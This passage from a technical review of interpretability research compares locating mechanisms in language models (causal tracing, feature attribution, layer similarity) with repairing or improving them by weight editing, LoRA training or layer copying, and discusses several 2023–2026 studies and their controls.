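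However, the formula can only lower a component's learning rate, and ordinary training was close to failing. At the highest rate, ordinary training left the model about as accurate as guessing a digit. Some of the benefit could therefore come from slower training in general. Shuffling the same learning rates among the components and training again could test this.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

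Doubts about using location to guide editing go back to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Two prominent methods for editing facts at the time used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layers to edit. In causal tracing, the researcher first adds noise to the name in a prompt. In one example, adding noise to "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

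Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They then used one of the editing methods, ROME, to make the model state something false instead. ROME changes the down matrix of a single MLP block. The success of an edit was

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If location guided editing, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the fact. Instead, the correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the method's default, and close to zero in most other layers. Knowing which layer they had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

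These percentages partly reflect how well ROME worked. Its average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This high success rate also makes the result important, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success in one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing helped predict success on that task, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

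An edit can override a fact by adding a stronger signal elsewhere, without changing the original. The result therefore doesn't show that tracing was wrong about where the model retrieves facts.

### Training before the point where a problem appears

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found a similar mismatch when they trained a model instead of editing it. MedGemma-4B answers questions about medical images, and its answers can depend on the wording. For one chest X-ray, the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No" was 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" but −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?".

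They traced part of this difference to one sparse autoencoder feature at layer 17, which was inactive for the first question and strongly active for the second. Removing the change in this feature recovered 28% of the lost margin, compared with an average of 8% for ten random features. They tested this on only one pair of questions, so it is weak evidence about the model's wording problem in general.

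They then trained LoRA adapters to give correct and consistent answers to paraphrases, and compared three groups of layers:

| Layers trained | Average gap between paraphrases | Reduction | Reported parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | – | – |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% | 4.8 million |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% | 4.4 million |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% | 7.9 million |

Training the early layers worked best, although the feature was at layer 17. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that this prevents sensitivity to wording from arising, so later layers have nothing to correct.

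The comparison is less even than the parameter counts suggest. The middle and late adapters both have about 0.88 million parameters per layer. At that rate, the eleven early layers would have about 9.6 million, twice the reported number. Either the early adapters had a lower rank or the count is wrong. If the count is wrong, their advantage could come from their size. Their six-point advantage is also small, and all three versions eliminated all answer changes on these questions. The results show that training layers away from the feature can work at least as well as training the layers around it.

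### Why locating and repairing can come apart

A model with only two weights shows one reason. Suppose the answer score is F = a · b · x, where a belongs to an early layer and b to a later one. With a = 0.5, b = 4 and x = 1, the score is 2. Setting either weight to zero lowers the score to 0, so ablation gives them equal importance. But the gradients are

∂F/∂a = bx = 4

∂F/∂b = ax = 0.5

Raising the score F to 3 takes an increase of 0.25 in a or 2 in b. A training step moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a small step of size η raises F by 16η through a and by 0.25η through b. Training a alone therefore raises F 64 times as fast at first as training b alone, even though the model depends equally on both.

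The best place to train depends on what the developer wants to preserve as well as on what needs to improve. If other tasks also use a, changing it will disturb them, and a slower change to b may do less harm.

A second reason is that the model may lack the ability. The search uses questions the model answers correctly, but retraining is meant to fix the ones it gets wrong. If the shortlisted matrices carry a shortcut, training them on similar stories could strengthen it. The training set therefore needs stories where the shortcut fails, such as the one with the empty tank.

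### Editing without training

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, compared direct edits with training on spatial puzzles. They started from a published edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B that changes the down matrices of layers 15 and 19. The edit raised accuracy from 0% to 22.1% on questions about where a landmark lies relative to an observer, and from 19.2% to 33.7% on StepGame, which requires combining several directions.

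The gain depended on the exact values of this edit. It disappeared when Yang and colleagues shuffled the changes within each matrix, keeping their overall size. But the edit seems to have removed an obstacle rather than added spatial reasoning, since the original model ran out of tokens on nearly every landmark question, while the edited model hardly ever did.

They then gave GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, access to the weights and activations so that it could improve the edited model further. It changed 85,519 values in four MLP output matrices, aiming at a direction that separated early and late stages of failed solutions. The result was no better than a random change of matching size:

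| Model | Landmark questions correct (of 128) | StepGame questions correct (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Published edit | 34 | 69 |
| With the further targeted edit | 31 | 65 |
| With a random change instead | 26 | 67 |

Training a rank-1 LoRA adapter across all 24 layers succeeded where these edits failed. The adapter had only 0.09% as many parameters as the model, and with it the model correctly answered every landmark question and 98.8% of the StepGame questions. The training data had to include worked solutions, since a larger adapter trained on answers alone did no better than the published edit. So training a small number of parameters can be enough, even without first locating the ability in the model.

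The adapter also cut accuracy on two distance-comparison tasks from over 90% to 2% or less, because the model now treated those questions as StepGame puzzles. Retraining a shortlist of matrices would carry the same risk. After training on valve stories, a model might answer any question that mentions a valve as if it involved a causal chain.

Editing works best when there is a single fault in a known location. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) created such a fault in a copy of Qwen3.5-27B by filling eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with strong noise. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 58.5% to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupted, and gave it tools to inspect, test and edit the copy.

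The model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model then limited extreme weights in the damaged matrix and 19 others, which raised accuracy to 33.0%. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy rose to 55.0%, a nearly complete repair, so the other 19 changes had made the result worse. Applying only those 19 changes did not repair the copy.

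This shows where the fault was, but not where the model's mathematical ability lies, because strong noise from one matrix can disrupt everything after it. An ordinary reasoning error also leaves no weight a thousand times larger than the median, so the same inspection wouldn't find it.

The model's edits to its own undamaged weights are closer to the usual problem. Many of its answers reached the token limit before they were finished. Its hidden states for finished and unfinished answers differed more in later layers, but edits based on that difference in late layers lowered accuracy. A similar edit at layer 8 raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%, so the layer with the largest difference was not the best one to edit. A later session raised accuracy by 6.6 points by adding the same constant to one set of biases in every linear-attention layer (linear attention is a cheaper form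 of attention that this model uses in many layers).

### Copying layers from a trained model

Comparing a model before and after reasoning training is another way to choose what to change. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, using six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They use "gradient" as brain researchers do, to mean a gradual ordering of regions, not the gradient of a loss.

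They recorded activations at 11 points in every layer and measured the similarity between all pairs of points. From these similarities they computed one coordinate per point, so that points with similar relations to the rest of the model got similar coordinates. For each layer, they then measured

change = |g_reasoning − g_base|

where g is the layer's average coordinate after aligning the two models. The layers with the largest changes formed a continuous span covering 15–35% of the model. This span was not where training had altered the weights most, since the median rank correlation between the two measures was −0.014.

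Lee and colleagues copied all the weights in the span from the reasoning model into a third model with the same architecture but only instruction training. This is weight patching applied to whole layers, whereas Sun and colleagues patched single heads and neurons. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 points on 87 problems from MATH-500, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics contests.

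The controls are stronger than in most of the other studies. The chosen span beat the average of equally wide spans elsewhere in all 18 comparisons across models and tests. It also beat spans chosen by how much the weights had changed. Models with the chosen span still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for spans that didn't overlap it. Beating the average doesn't show that the chosen span is the best one, and Lee and colleagues don't claim it is.

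The problems used to choose the span affected the results. Spans chosen using AIME problems, which the models found harder, beat the average of three random spans in only three of six models for the 2024 contest and one of six for 2025. This supports choosing questions that the model can answer. Part of the gain may also come from writing longer solutions. On the MATH-500 problems, making the original model write more worked better than copying the layers in two of the five models tested, but on the contests, copying the layers worked better in four of the five.

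Copying layers 13–18 of a medical model into the general model it came from raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. Copying the general model's layers back into the medical model should have removed some medical knowledge, but accuracy went from 73.0% to 73.8%. The medical model therefore didn't need its own version of these layers to maintain its accuracy on the exam questions.

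### Mechanisms that move during training

A shortlist describes a model before retraining, and retraining may change which matrices matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained all the weights on a task and repeatedly measured the causal effect I of each connection between weight matrices. The distance between the original model and a later version was

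distance = Σ |I_before − I_after|

summed over all connections and scaled to allow for differences between tasks. The important connections changed substantially, even on a task where the model already scored above 85%. Connections involving attention matrices changed much more than those involving MLP matrices.

Chen and colleagues conclude that freezing everything outside the original shortlist can prevent the model from using matrices it would otherwise have come to rely on. They suspect that earlier successes came mostly from tasks about stored facts, which depend on the more stable MLP blocks. Causal reasoning may be more prone to this problem because attention must carry information between the parts of a story.

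Some of the movement may be measurement noise. Rankings of attention connections were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues measured the connections on different samples from the same task. Two measurements of an unchanged model would therefore differ, and that difference is the baseline for judging the movement.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) proposes selecting components using an estimate of the weights after training. In its tests, this worked better than using the current weights or the weights after a trial round of training. A trial round would still be a useful check on the causal shortlist. The researcher can briefly train all matrices in a copy of the model, recompute the contrast scores and compare the new shortlist with the original. If the two differ more than repeated shortlists from the model before this training do, the original is a poor guide to which matrices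 to freeze.
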